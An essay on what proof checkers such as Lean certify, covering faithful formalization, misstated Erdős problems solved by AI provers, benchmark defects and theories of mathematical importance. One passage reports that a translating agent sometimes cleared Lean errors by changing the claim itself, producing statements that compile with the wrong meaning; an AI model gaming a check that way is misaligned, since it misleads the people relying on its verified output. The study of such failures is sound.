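# Relevance and importance of machine-proved theorems: what proof checkers do not certify

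## What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if each step follows from stated axioms and rules. Examples include Rocq, Isabelle and Lean. Lean began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians. Its users share Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems, and Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* puts the number of theorems at 285,000. Provers, which are AI systems that search for proofs, now write Lean code, and a checker can confirm their output without anyone reading it. This confirms that a theorem follows from its axioms, but not that it answers the question someone had in mind or that anyone has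 a reason to want it.

Here are two theorems as a Lean user might enter them:

```
theorem product : 271 * 38 = 10298 := by decide

theorem fermat : FermatLastTheorem := ...
```

The theorem `product` is a multiplication picked at random, and the command `decide` settles a claim by calculation. `fermat` is Fermat's Last Theorem: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Mathematicians looked for a proof for over 350 years before Andrew Wiles published one in 1995. The dots stand for a complete Lean proof by the AI model Claude. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes that proof. When Lean accepts either theorem, its editor shows the same two blue check marks beside it.

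The command `#print axioms` gives a more detailed report, listing the axioms on which a theorem rests, but this does not help much in telling trivial theorems from others. It lists three axioms for Fermat's Last Theorem and none for the multiplication. It lists the same three for `nextOdd`, a toy function in the Lean reference manual that returns a whole number if it is odd and the next number up if it is not, together with a proof that it does so.

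### From axioms to acceptance

A proof checker needs axioms, definitions, a formal statement (a claim written in the checker's language) and a proof. An early machine proof dates from 1954, when Martin Davis programmed a vacuum-tube computer to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Pantsar (2024), in *Theorem proving in artificial neural networks*, thinks this may have been the first general theorem that a computer proved.

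In Lean, a natural number n is defined to be even if there is a natural number k with n = k + k. The formal statement is that for all natural numbers m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even. Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The proof here is therefore a function that takes a number r with m = r + r and a number s with n = s + s, and returns a number k with a proof that m + n = k + k. The function returns k = r + s, and the proof of the equation uses library lemmas for reordering sums.

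The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks this object piece by piece. It confirms that r + s is a natural number, that each lemma exists and fits the terms the proof applies it to, and that the lemmas together prove (r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s). Finally, it checks that the type of the whole object matches the formal statement. If the proof had used k = r + s + 1, it would have had to prove a false equation, and the kernel would have rejected it.

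Axioms are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. The first makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. The second applies when a user groups elements into classes by a relation, and it makes the classes of related elements equal. The third, the axiom of choice, supplies an element of any type that has one. Users can declare more axioms, and declaring 0 = 1 would let them prove anything, so a careful reader checks which axioms a proof uses.

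Hardly anyone writes long proof objects by hand. People and programs write tactics, which are commands like `decide` that build the object, and the kernel checks the result. According to Lean's manual, a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the system, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes tactics as untrusted code for the same reason. A language model that writes proofs doesn't need to be trusted either. It may guess, and its account of its own reasoning may be nonsense, but if the kernel accepts the proof object, the theorem is proved.

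"Accepted" therefore means only that the kernel has confirmed a proof of this formal statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The developers of Lean warn that the blue marks appear even if an earlier theorem contains `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, though the axiom report does reveal it. For code that might be deliberately misleading, a category in which they include unreviewed AI-generated proofs, they recommend a tool called comparator. It builds the proof in an isolated environment, exports it, replays it through one or more checkers and compares the theorem with a statement that a person wrote beforehand. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let a false theorem through, as Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, mentions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

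Users can greatly reduce this kind of doubt. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Volunteers ran it through Lean's kernel and several independent checkers written in different programming languages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two of these checkers are mathematically guaranteed to accept no false proof if set theory is sound. After these checks, it is hard to see how the logic could be wrong.

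More checking does not reduce the other doubt, which is whether the formal statement means what its reader intended. Lean's developers describe four levels of scrutiny, from the blue marks up to comparator, and at every level they list the assumption that the formal statement is the one its reader wanted. If someone had defined "even" so that n is even whenever n = k for some k, every number would be even, and the kernel would still accept the theorem about sums. Anthropic reports that in the Fermat run people wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. People therefore had to judge only whether that line stated the theorem correctly, and the only check on it was a comparison with Mathlib's version, which human experts had reviewed.

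### True theorems without end

Acceptance by a proof checker is not a useful guide to a theorem's value, because true theorems are plentiful. Anyone who has one theorem can produce as many more as they like without a new idea.

The Lean kernel accepts an unlimited number of theorems that follow trivially from `fermat`. Setting n = 5 gives a theorem about fifth powers, setting n = 6 gives one about sixth powers, and so on. Each takes only a few characters, because the proof of a "for all" statement in Lean is a function that can be applied to a particular number. Weakening a theorem is just as easy. "P" implies "P or Q" for any Q, and a theorem about all numbers remains true if one adds the needless condition that a is divisible by 17. One can also join a theorem to an unrelated fact, as in "Fermat's Last Theorem holds and 271 × 38 = 10,298", and then join the result to another multiplication.

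Logical implication cannot separate trivial theorems from important ones. Within a fixed system of axioms, every theorem follows from the axioms alone, so every theorem implies every other. A multiplication fact, for example, implies Fermat's Last Theorem. Any ranking has to come from something else, such as the length of the proof, the use people make of the result, or what they already knew. The case n = 5 of Fermat's Last Theorem was a real achievement when Dirichlet and Legendre settled it in the 1820s. It is now a corollary that nobody would publish, though its formal statement has not changed.

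*Alchemy* (2024) generates training data by changing existing Lean theorems according to symbolic rules, and reports that this raised the number of theorems in Mathlib by an order of magnitude. The new theorems were used to make a language model better at proving things, and a large number of theorems is useful for that purpose. The paper describes the work as experimenting with a great many theorems in the hope of finding gold among them, which rightly suggests that few will be valuable. A group of maintainers decides which contributions to accept into the Mathlib library itself, and a valid proof alone is not enough.

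The idea of generating everything is almost as old as AI. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon discussed it in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), their study of the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. For comparison, they described a procedure they called the British Museum algorithm, after the monkeys who would, given time, type out every book in the museum. It starts with the axioms, each of which counts as a one-step proof. It then applies every permitted operation to every expression it has, substituting for variables, replacing symbols by their definitions, and adding B wherever it has both "A" and "A implies B". The results form the next layer. The procedure discards duplicates, compares each new expression with the theorem wanted, and repeats.

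If a proof exists, some layer contains it, so in principle the method will find it. In practice, the layers soon become too large to search. Each is many times larger than the one before, and most of what it adds is variants of the kind above, which repeat the same few truths under new substitutions.

The Logic Theorist did far better by working backwards from a stated goal and following rules of thumb about which steps looked promising. That shortened the search, but the goals still came from Whitehead and Russell. Without their list, the British Museum procedure would run just as well, but nothing in it would mark any output as a place to stop. Pantsar makes the same complaint about later software, that an automated prover could list a million theorems of which mathematicians would probably find only a few interesting. Current provers are much stronger than the ones he had in mind, and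 language models may have learned something about what mathematicians like, but the kernel does not use that information when it checks a proof.

### What acceptance leaves open

A checked proof does not guarantee that the theorem answers the question its recipient meant to ask, that it matters, or that it advances a line of research. The recipient still has to judge each of these.

Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra, had been open since 1960 when OpenAI included a claimed proof among the 722 manuscripts it released in October 2026. Buzzard points out on Xena that the headline theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though he considers the corollary impressive in its own right. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who learns that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily conclude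 that a checker had confirmed it. The code lacks a faithful formalization of the conjecture, which is a formal statement with the same meaning as the original question in ordinary words.

A theorem can lack importance even when everyone agrees on what it says. The Logic Theorist found a proof of theorem 2.85 of *Principia* that people judged more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's. Newell and Simon submitted it to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it. According to Pantsar, the reason was that the system of *Principia* was out of date, and the journal apparently gave no weight to the fact that a computer had found the proof. Historians of AI now treat the same proof as a landmark. Both sides could accept that the proof was valid and still disagree about what a journal of logic should publish.

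The checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that a formal result can faithfully state a famous theorem without advancing its field. Buzzard has led a community project to formalize the theorem since 2024, and according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's version. Number theorists already had a proof, and Claude followed a simplified account of Wiles's argument. But Buzzard told Anthropic that it was a big step in a different program, the effort to put the whole mathematical literature into checkable form. Whether a result counts as an advance therefore depends on which program it is judged against.

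Checking a proof can sometimes advance the mathematics too. In Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow doubted that formalization yields anything besides certainty, and wondered whether a Lean-verified proof that P ≠ NP, the central open problem of his field, would satisfy anyone who could not understand it. A reader replied with Terence Tao's experience of formalizing a recent proof in combinatorics. When someone suggested an improvement to an early step, the Lean version gave the team a better final constant at once, and a contributor found a simpler argument because the library lacked a heavy theorem. But these gains went to people who knew the proof well and were working on its parts, and someone who receives a finished file is not in that position.

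That position has become common. When a person picked each theorem and then spent months or years formalizing it, they judged the question, its importance and the direction before the checking, and nobody had to list those judgments separately. Claude's Fermat proof took eleven days. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines, too many for any human to digest, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day of its release. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he says he presented a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

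People have slowly begun to read the proof. Леви reports in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* that another Anthropic researcher has cut the code to a small fraction of its length, and that mathematicians have begun a project on Tao's blog to turn it into readable text. In this case the statement was Mathlib's own and the problem's importance was never in question, so the remaining task is to find out what mathematicians can learn from the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

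## When a correct theorem answers a different question

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis began from a formal statement already in Mathlib. Most questions have no such statement, so someone has to work out what to ask and then write it formally.

### From an interest to a proof

Suppose a programmer is writing software that needs prime numbers about 300 digits long. Her program picks a random number of that size and counts upwards until it reaches a prime, and she wants to know whether this will take too long. She asks, "Is there a limit to how far apart neighbouring primes can be?" A colleague or a language model turns the question into a formal statement, and a prover tries to prove it.

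Each step can fail. The question may not capture what she cares about, since she is interested in typical 300-digit numbers but has asked about the worst case among all primes. The formal statement may differ from the question. The proof may not establish the formal statement, which is the only one of these failures the kernel can catch. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) makes the same distinction for the problem sets researchers use to test provers.

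Some errors are in the source before anyone translates it into Lean. One of the 325 problems in ProverBench gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The pair x = 1, y = 4 solves the equation and makes u equal to 2, but 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. The source had swapped x and u, so even an accurate translation would have been false.

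### Kinds of miss

The programmer's colleague might write either of these statements:

```
def oneLimit : Prop :=
  ∃ C : ℕ, ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → ∃ q : ℕ, q.Prime ∧ p < q ∧ q ≤ p + C

def limitForEach : Prop :=
  ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → ∃ C : ℕ, ∃ q : ℕ, q.Prime ∧ p < q ∧ q ≤ p + C
```

The two statements differ only in the order of "there is a C" and "for every prime p". `oneLimit` is false because no single number C bounds the gap after every prime. `limitForEach` is true because C can depend on p. By Euclid's theorem there is always a larger prime, so we can take the next prime q and let C be q − p. A prover given `limitForEach` would return a valid proof, and a hasty reader would conclude that the gaps between primes are bounded.

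A theorem can also be true because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is a theorem, since there are no such primes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found such a case in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The formal statement was meant to make N the smallest period of a sequence, so it required that no number below N be a period. But zero is a period of every sequence, because shifting by zero places changes nothing. No positive N could meet the requirement, so a prover could derive any conclusion from it.

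Lean's natural numbers include zero, so someone formalizing the question of whether a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in whole numbers has to exclude zero to rule out trivial answers such as 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean also gives every arithmetic operation a value. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 and 2/0 are both 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning in cases the textbook doesn't spell out.

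Weaker variants are harder to notice because nothing in them is wrong. A textbook might ask the reader to prove that x² + y² ≥ 2xy and to determine when equality holds. A formal statement of the inequality alone leaves out half of the exercise. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a benchmark problem with this defect.

Finally, a formal statement may match a problem's original wording, but that wording may have been careless. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on ErdosProblems.com. Problem 370 is about whole numbers n for which the largest prime factor of n is below √n and the largest prime factor of n + 1 is below √(n + 1). According to primereboot, which hosts a copy of the site's entry, Stefan Steinerberger pointed out that n = m² − 1 settles it. This n factors as (m − 1)(m + 1), and n + 1 is m², so if m and m + 1 are both composite,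 all the prime factors are small enough. For m = 8, n is 63, whose largest prime factor is 7, and n + 1 is 64, whose only prime factor is 2. Erdős and his co-author Ronald Graham had written that very little was known about this problem, so they presumably meant something else, but the entry does not include a guess at what.

### Problems 124 and 728

In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Erdős problem 124 to Harmonic's prover Aristotle, which found a Lean proof within hours. The problem concerns sums of distinct powers of a base, which are the numbers whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1. In base 3 the first few are 1, 3, 4, 9 and 10. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the problem asks whether every large enough whole number is the sum of one such number from each base. The general question allows any set of bases d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to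 at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 they add up to exactly 1.

Erdős had posed this problem in two forms. In a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, the sums could use only powers of each base d from dᵏ upwards, for some k ≥ 1, which excluded the number 1. The bases also had to have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. Two collections of problems from 1997 omit these restrictions, so the sums can use 1 as a power of every base.

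This makes the problem easy to solve with a known result, Brown's criterion. If all the available powers are listed in increasing order, starting from 1, and each is at most one more than the sum of those before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of distinct entries in the list. For any power x in the list, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), and summing over all the bases gives at least x − 1, as the criterion requires. If the powers start at dᵏ instead, the sums fall short and the argument fails.

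In the Lean community chat thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, opened by Nguyễn (2025), Buzzard asked for someone who cared about the Erdős problems to confirm the statement before everyone got excited. Within hours, Bloom replied that the formalization was correct for a question Erdős had asked in at least one place, but that this was the easier of two versions and the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao's explanation that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which nobody noticed until Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem.

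Alexeev had described his Lean statement as faithful to the conjecture on the website, or slightly stronger, and he was right. The intended meaning was lost between the 1996 paper and the 1997 collections. Bloom suspected that Erdős might have miswritten the problem, though he called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's open collection of problems in Lean. In that collection, *Erdős Problem 124* now has a separate formal statement for each version. It credits the solution of the first to Alexeev and Aristotle and lists the second as a conjecture.

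People saw the difficulty with problem 728 sooner. The problem is to find whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both larger than some fixed small fraction of n, such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n by more than a given multiple of log n. Here a! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a. Stated this way, the problem has a trivial solution. If a = b = n, both products are n!·n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than the given multiple of log n when n is large. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* warns that the website showed a trivial version, and its own formal statement adds an upper limit, so that a + b − n must lie between two multiples of log n.

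*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof he had obtained with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle. The problem's wording on the site was vague, and participants in its forum could not tell whether he had proved the version Erdős intended. They agreed to call it a partial result and settled on what the problem should be. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be strengthened to prove that version, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof. The new theorem keeps a and b below a fixed fraction of n, which rules out a = n. According to Google DeepMind's entry, this appears to answer the question in the spirit Erdős intended.

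Such mismatches are common when AI systems work through the list in bulk. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind research agent on the 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025. The agent wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and an AI filter passed 212 of them. Human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63, about a fifth, addressed the problem that Erdős had meant.

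Most of the 50 misses came from misread conventions. Bloom's site defines terms such as "complete", which has a strong and a weak sense, but nobody had given the agent these definitions, and it often chose a valid reading that wasn't the intended one. The rest came from slips on the website or in Erdős's own papers. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom had already worked out the most sensible reading of many unclear problems when he compiled the list, so there would probably have been more misses without him.

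Problem 75 worries me less for its difficulty than for how little warning it gave.

One Erdős problem asks for a graph that needs uncountably many colours although every finite piece of it contains a large set of unconnected points. The agent gave a correct and nontrivial solution. Feng and colleagues then learned from outside experts that the listed problem was not the intended one. The website had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it, though he stated it correctly in two others. Unlike in problem 124, the proof was not easy enough to suggest that the statement was flawed.

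### Testing a formal statement

The simplest tests look for statements that are too easy or plainly false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search for numerical counterexamples and for hypotheses that contradict each other. They ran these and other checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and found 398 defects that Lean could certify. Many of the versions contain the same problems, so these counts don't give an error rate. Automated probes also tested the 200 Lean statements in *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of research problems. They tried both the right answer and a wrong one for settled questions, and both answers for open yes-or-no questions. None of the probes proved or refuted a statement. One AI reviewer then looked for loopholes in each statement while another compared it with its source clause by clause.

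A probe of this kind would have caught `limitForEach`, because mathematicians know that the gaps between primes have no limit, so a quick proof of the opposite is a warning. It would not catch problem 75, because the misstated version takes real work to solve.

A second test is to derive consequences that should follow from the statement. If one number C bounds every gap between primes, then any C consecutive whole numbers from 2 onwards must include a prime. This follows from `oneLimit` but not from `limitForEach`, so someone who tried to derive it from the latter would find the mistake. The test also works on definitions. Google DeepMind's entry for problem 124 includes the case of bases 3, 4 and 7, which Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li proved, and Carl Pomerance's observation that the condition on the fractions is necessary. A badly wrong Lean definition of the sums would probably contradict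 one of these. But both facts concern the version in which 1 is available, so they cannot show which version Erdős had in mind.

Any finite list of such tests raises a philosophical worry. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg argue that we cannot trust language models to settle on the same concepts as human mathematicians, however reliable the models become, and that computer verification does not close the gap. They adapt Saul Kripke's puzzle, drawn from Wittgenstein, that every sum a person has ever done fits addition but also fits some other rule that differs from addition only for numbers nobody has tried. Their argument seems right about tests by example. It is less troubling for a finished formal statement, because its definitions are written out in full and the kernel applies them the same way every time. People can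 read these definitions, but they still have to understand them correctly.

A third test compares two formalizations that different people or models wrote independently. One might define an even number as k + k for some k, and the other as a number that leaves remainder 0 on division by 2. A prover then tries to derive each statement from the other. Any two theorems imply each other, so a derivation is weak evidence that they mean the same thing unless it uses the statement it starts from. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure that checks for this. The procedure proved 113 of 183 pairs of translations equivalent, all of which had already passed a screening for faithfulness. All 46 pairs with the same encoding passed, but only 67 of the 137 with different encodings did. The remaining 70 are undecided, because a failed search for a proof does not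 show that two statements differ. Agreement does not rule out a shared error either, since two careful translators of problem 75 would have copied the same omission.

The test most people can follow is to have the formal statement translated back into words, ideally by someone who has not seen the original question. `limitForEach` becomes "after every prime there is another prime at some finite distance", and the programmer can see that she did not ask this. But she can miss smaller differences in a translation, because "for every natural number n" reads the same to her whether or not n can be zero.

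To measure how often translations go wrong, Zhang and colleagues asked AI systems to write 227 statements from four university textbooks in Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search the library and retry after an error message, produced 198 translations that compiled, but only 131 were accepted. Three people reviewed the other 67, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed 54 as mistranslations. Almost a quarter of the 227 statements had therefore become valid Lean with the wrong meaning. Error messages from Lean accounted for most of the agent's gain in translations that compiled, but an agent can remove an error by changing the claim, and nearly half of that gain failed the faithfulness check.

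Newer models do far better on the same statements. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single attempts. A closer review of the 54 it rejected found 4 real translation errors, under 1% of the 454 translations. One of the two reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5, which was therefore checking some of its own translations. The true error rate is probably somewhat higher, because this count omits errors in translations the judge accepted. When an expert read 70 accepted translations by the older agent, 3 were wrong.

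These are textbook statements, and Mathlib has most of the concepts they use. There is much less evidence for theorems from research papers. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the first author checked seven machine translations of such theorems and found four faithful. Of the other three, one lost half of an "if and only if", one had an unfilled placeholder in its central definition, and one reduced a probability to something trivial. All four faithful translations came from papers that had been used to choose the translating model, so the success rate on new papers could be lower, but seven cases are too few to tell.

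People judge all of these tests against human reading, which has its own errors. The reviewers in Zhang's study agreed with one another on 76% to 91% of cases. In one case, they disagreed about whether a statement includes a property that Lean's type already supplies. Even so, *M2F* (2026), a system for translating whole textbooks, uses an expert's audit as its only test of faithfulness, on the grounds that AI reviewers can share the failures of the AI translators they review. The expert read every textbook statement that served as a target for proof and changed none of them.

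### A faithful answer to the wrong question

All these tests compare a formal statement with a question in words or with other mathematics, so they don't show whether the question was the right one to ask.

Suppose the programmer's colleague writes `oneLimit`, the faithful version, and a prover refutes it. For any n, the numbers n! + 2, n! + 3 and so on up to n! + n are all composite, because n! + k is divisible by k, so gaps between primes can be as long as you like. She concludes that her search might never finish in reasonable time and abandons it. But around 300 digits, about one number in 690 is prime, and her program would usually have found one quickly. Every step after her question was correct, but she needed a theorem about the average gap.

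Mathematicians make a more understandable version of the same slip. The forum's version of problem 728 asks whether a + b can exceed n by a multiple of log n. Sothanaphan takes the underlying question to be how large the excess can be. The logarithm probably came from an older problem in which a!·b! has to divide n! alone, where Erdős had shown that the excess is never more than a multiple of log n. In problem 728 the extra factor (a + b − n)! gives more room. Tao observed that the proof's own method reaches an excess of about e^(c√(log n)) for some constant c, which eventually outgrows every multiple of log n. The checked theorem correctly answers the agreed question, but a person had to read the argument to see that the question was too weak. Sothanaphan does not know whether even the larger bound can be substantially improved.

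## What mathematicians mean by an important result

The programmer who asked about gaps between primes needed the prime number theorem, which implies that primes near a large number N are on average about ln N apart, where ln is the natural logarithm. Mathematicians count this theorem among the great results of the nineteenth century, but hardly any of them would give its usefulness for programs like hers as the reason.

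The four-colour theorem says that four colours are always enough to colour the regions of a flat map so that no two with a common border match. The question had been open since the 1850s when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken settled it in 1976, using a computer to work through well over a thousand cases. For comparison, the Cambridge number theorist G. H. Hardy gave an example in 1940 of a result with little in it. It states that the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals are 8712 (4 × 2178) and 9801 (9 × 1089). This holds only if we exclude numbers that read the same both ways, such as 1111, and numbers that end in zero, such as 5100 (340 × 15), as Hardy presumably intended.

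Proof checkers have accepted the first two theorems, and a program can prove the reversal theorem by testing 9,000 numbers. Mathematicians need a standard other than correctness to rank the three, and the best-known accounts of that standard conflict.

### Theorems that save thought

Henri Poincaré, the leading French mathematician of the early 1900s, began from the fact that nobody can know everything. Mathematicians can form millions of combinations from the objects they already know, and most of these are worthless. The ones worth choosing can be used many times. In a world with 60 billion equally common chemical elements, he wrote, every pebble would be a new substance, and knowing one would not help with the next. He therefore measured a fact by how much thought it saves. A formula that solves every equation of some type saves a lot of thought. So does a good definition, because one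 well-chosen word can replace an argument that people used to repeat in full.

By this measure the prime number theorem ranks first and the reversal theorem a distant last, because the reversal theorem saves no one any work. The four-colour theorem lies between them. It covers every map, but its proof relies on a long calculation. Poincaré thought that when a long calculation leads to a simple result, mathematicians stay dissatisfied until they see how they could have foreseen it. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the method will work again.

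Hardy preferred to call important theorems serious. For him, a serious theorem connects significant ideas, and an idea is significant if it has natural and illuminating links with many others. He thought that such ideas need generality and depth, but admitted that he could define neither precisely. A general idea is used in proofs of many kinds of theorem. He pictured depth as layers. A theorem about whole numbers is deep if mathematicians have to dig below the whole numbers to prove it. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses only divisibility, so Hardy called that theorem very important but not very deep. He thought the prime number theorem much deeper, because its proof needed the modern theory of functions. He distinguished depth from difficulty, since a superficial theorem can be very hard to prove. Hardy died before Appel and Haken used a computer to check the many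 cases in their proof of the four colour theorem, but he had called the enumeration of cases one of the duller forms of argument.

Hardy dismissed the reversal theorem partly because it allowed no significant generalization. The example has since become the subject of an article, *Value Judgments in Mathematics* (2024). The number 2178 is 22 × 99, and 8712 is 88 × 99. Replacing 99 by 999 gives 21,978 and 87,912, which are again reversals of each other, and the second is again four times the first. Every further 9 gives another pair. The fact therefore generalizes to infinitely many numbers, though mathematicians do little else with the longer ones either, so Hardy's verdict has to rest on the word "significant".

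Poincaré and Hardy would probably rank the three theorems in the same order, but for different reasons. Poincaré equated a theorem's importance with the thought it saves, while Hardy regarded its consequences only as evidence of its seriousness. They also disagreed about usefulness. Neither wanted mathematicians to wait for orders from engineers, but Poincaré would have sent most of them to work on problems that come from nature, while Hardy thought the useful parts of mathematics were on the whole the dull ones.

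### Understanding, problems and uses

A theorem saves thought only if somebody understands it. The geometer William Thurston started from this idea in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), where he replaced the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with the question of how they advance human understanding of mathematics. He gave the example of people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and find that they didn't want the list. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem also reflected a wish to understand the result, which few people doubted.

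Thurston also explained why a formal statement is a poor record of understanding. A mathematician can think of a derivative as the slope of a tangent, as a speed, or as the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point. Mathematicians need several of these pictures, but translating them into precise definitions starts to erase the differences between them.

The four-colour theorem ranks much lower by Thurston's standard, at least with its 1976 proof. In one respect it ranks even below the reversal theorem, because anyone who has seen the factor 99 knows exactly why 8712 works. But that small insight doesn't help people think about anything else, and Thurston cared whether people come to think more effectively about mathematics.

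People who quote Thurston's essay often forget that he was defending himself, according to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026). Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they replied that he had moved the discussion away from the central issues, which for them were honesty about what a publication proves and the goal of a written proof. Provers and proof checkers have since made much of that written record easier to produce. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, concludes that the product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems were always what was left over from it. This is a little too simple, because people also build on theorems they have not understood. Formalizing can also produce understanding. A reader commenting on the blog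 Computational Complexity credits the formalization of complex analysis with a new proof of Cauchy's integral theorem that starts from rectangles and avoids a hard theorem about closed curves.

Timothy Gowers's essay "The Two Cultures of Mathematics" (2000) distinguishes mathematicians who want to understand mathematics in order to solve problems from those who solve problems in order to understand mathematics. The first group ranks the four-colour theorem very highly because it answers a famous question that had been open for more than a century. The second group considers the prime number theorem a greater achievement because of the theory that grew up around it. Gowers, who works on the problem-solving side, thought that mathematicians undervalued fields such as combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements. He argued that these fields do have general ideas, but often as rules of thumb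 that nobody states as theorems.

In a 1960 essay on the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics, the physicist Eugene Wigner observed that mathematicians develop concepts for their own reasons, and physicists then find that these concepts describe nature with an accuracy nobody can explain. The essay suggests a test of importance, though not a theory of it, which is whether people outside mathematics need the result. Hardy would have rejected this test. The prime number theorem passes it because programmers can use the theorem to estimate how long a search for a large prime will take. The four-colour theorem does less well, since mapmakers have never had much use for it.

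In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), Terence Tao lists 21 things people mean by the phrase, including solving a major problem, inventing a technique, explaining well, finding applications, and settling a topic for good. He doesn't choose among them, and he sees no obvious way to rank all mathematics in a single order. The four-colour theorem is strong on problem-solving and the prime number theorem on depth, but there is no fixed rule for how much of one quality makes up for a lack of the other. Fields also differ in what they need, and those needs change. One field may be short of solutions, while another has plenty and needs a theory to organise them.

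*Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education* (2022) criticizes the list on ethical grounds. It argues that mathematicians treat work as good if it meets any one criterion, and that they mostly judge it without reference to society or ethics. It proposes adding a condition that the work must also avoid certain ethical wrongs. A fast method for factoring large numbers would rate very highly on several of Tao's criteria, but it would also break much of the encryption now in use. Tao does include applications and teaching, but only as ways for mathematics to be good.

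### Why importance is not a property of a proof

A proof's importance, unlike its length, cannot be determined from the file alone, and it can change when the file does not. The first copy of a proof is valuable partly because nobody had it before, whereas a second copy with exactly the same steps adds nothing to mathematics.

A proof's value therefore depends on what else people have already proved. This is why the case n = 5 of Fermat's Last Theorem lost its standing, and why Hardy's judgment of the prime number theorem's depth is now dated. He thought the proof required the theory of functions, but in the late 1940s Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős proved the theorem without it. The theorem's formal statement stayed the same, but one of his reasons for calling it deep no longer held.

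A new proof of an old theorem can also matter a great deal. In 1975 Endre Szemerédi proved that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced runs of every finite length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23. Hillel Furstenberg soon proved it again with ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. The conclusion was not new, but Tao recounts that Furstenberg and others used the method to prove many further theorems, some of which still had no elementary proof when Tao wrote.

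A proof's value also depends on who is judging and for what purpose. In the 1970s Thurston conjectured that every three-dimensional space of a certain kind breaks up into pieces with standard geometries. Most topologists considered the hyperbolic geometry he used an obscure side branch, although differential geometers understood parts of it. Topologists took a while to see what the conjecture meant and why it was relevant to them. Grigori Perelman later proved it, which also solved the most famous open problem in topology.

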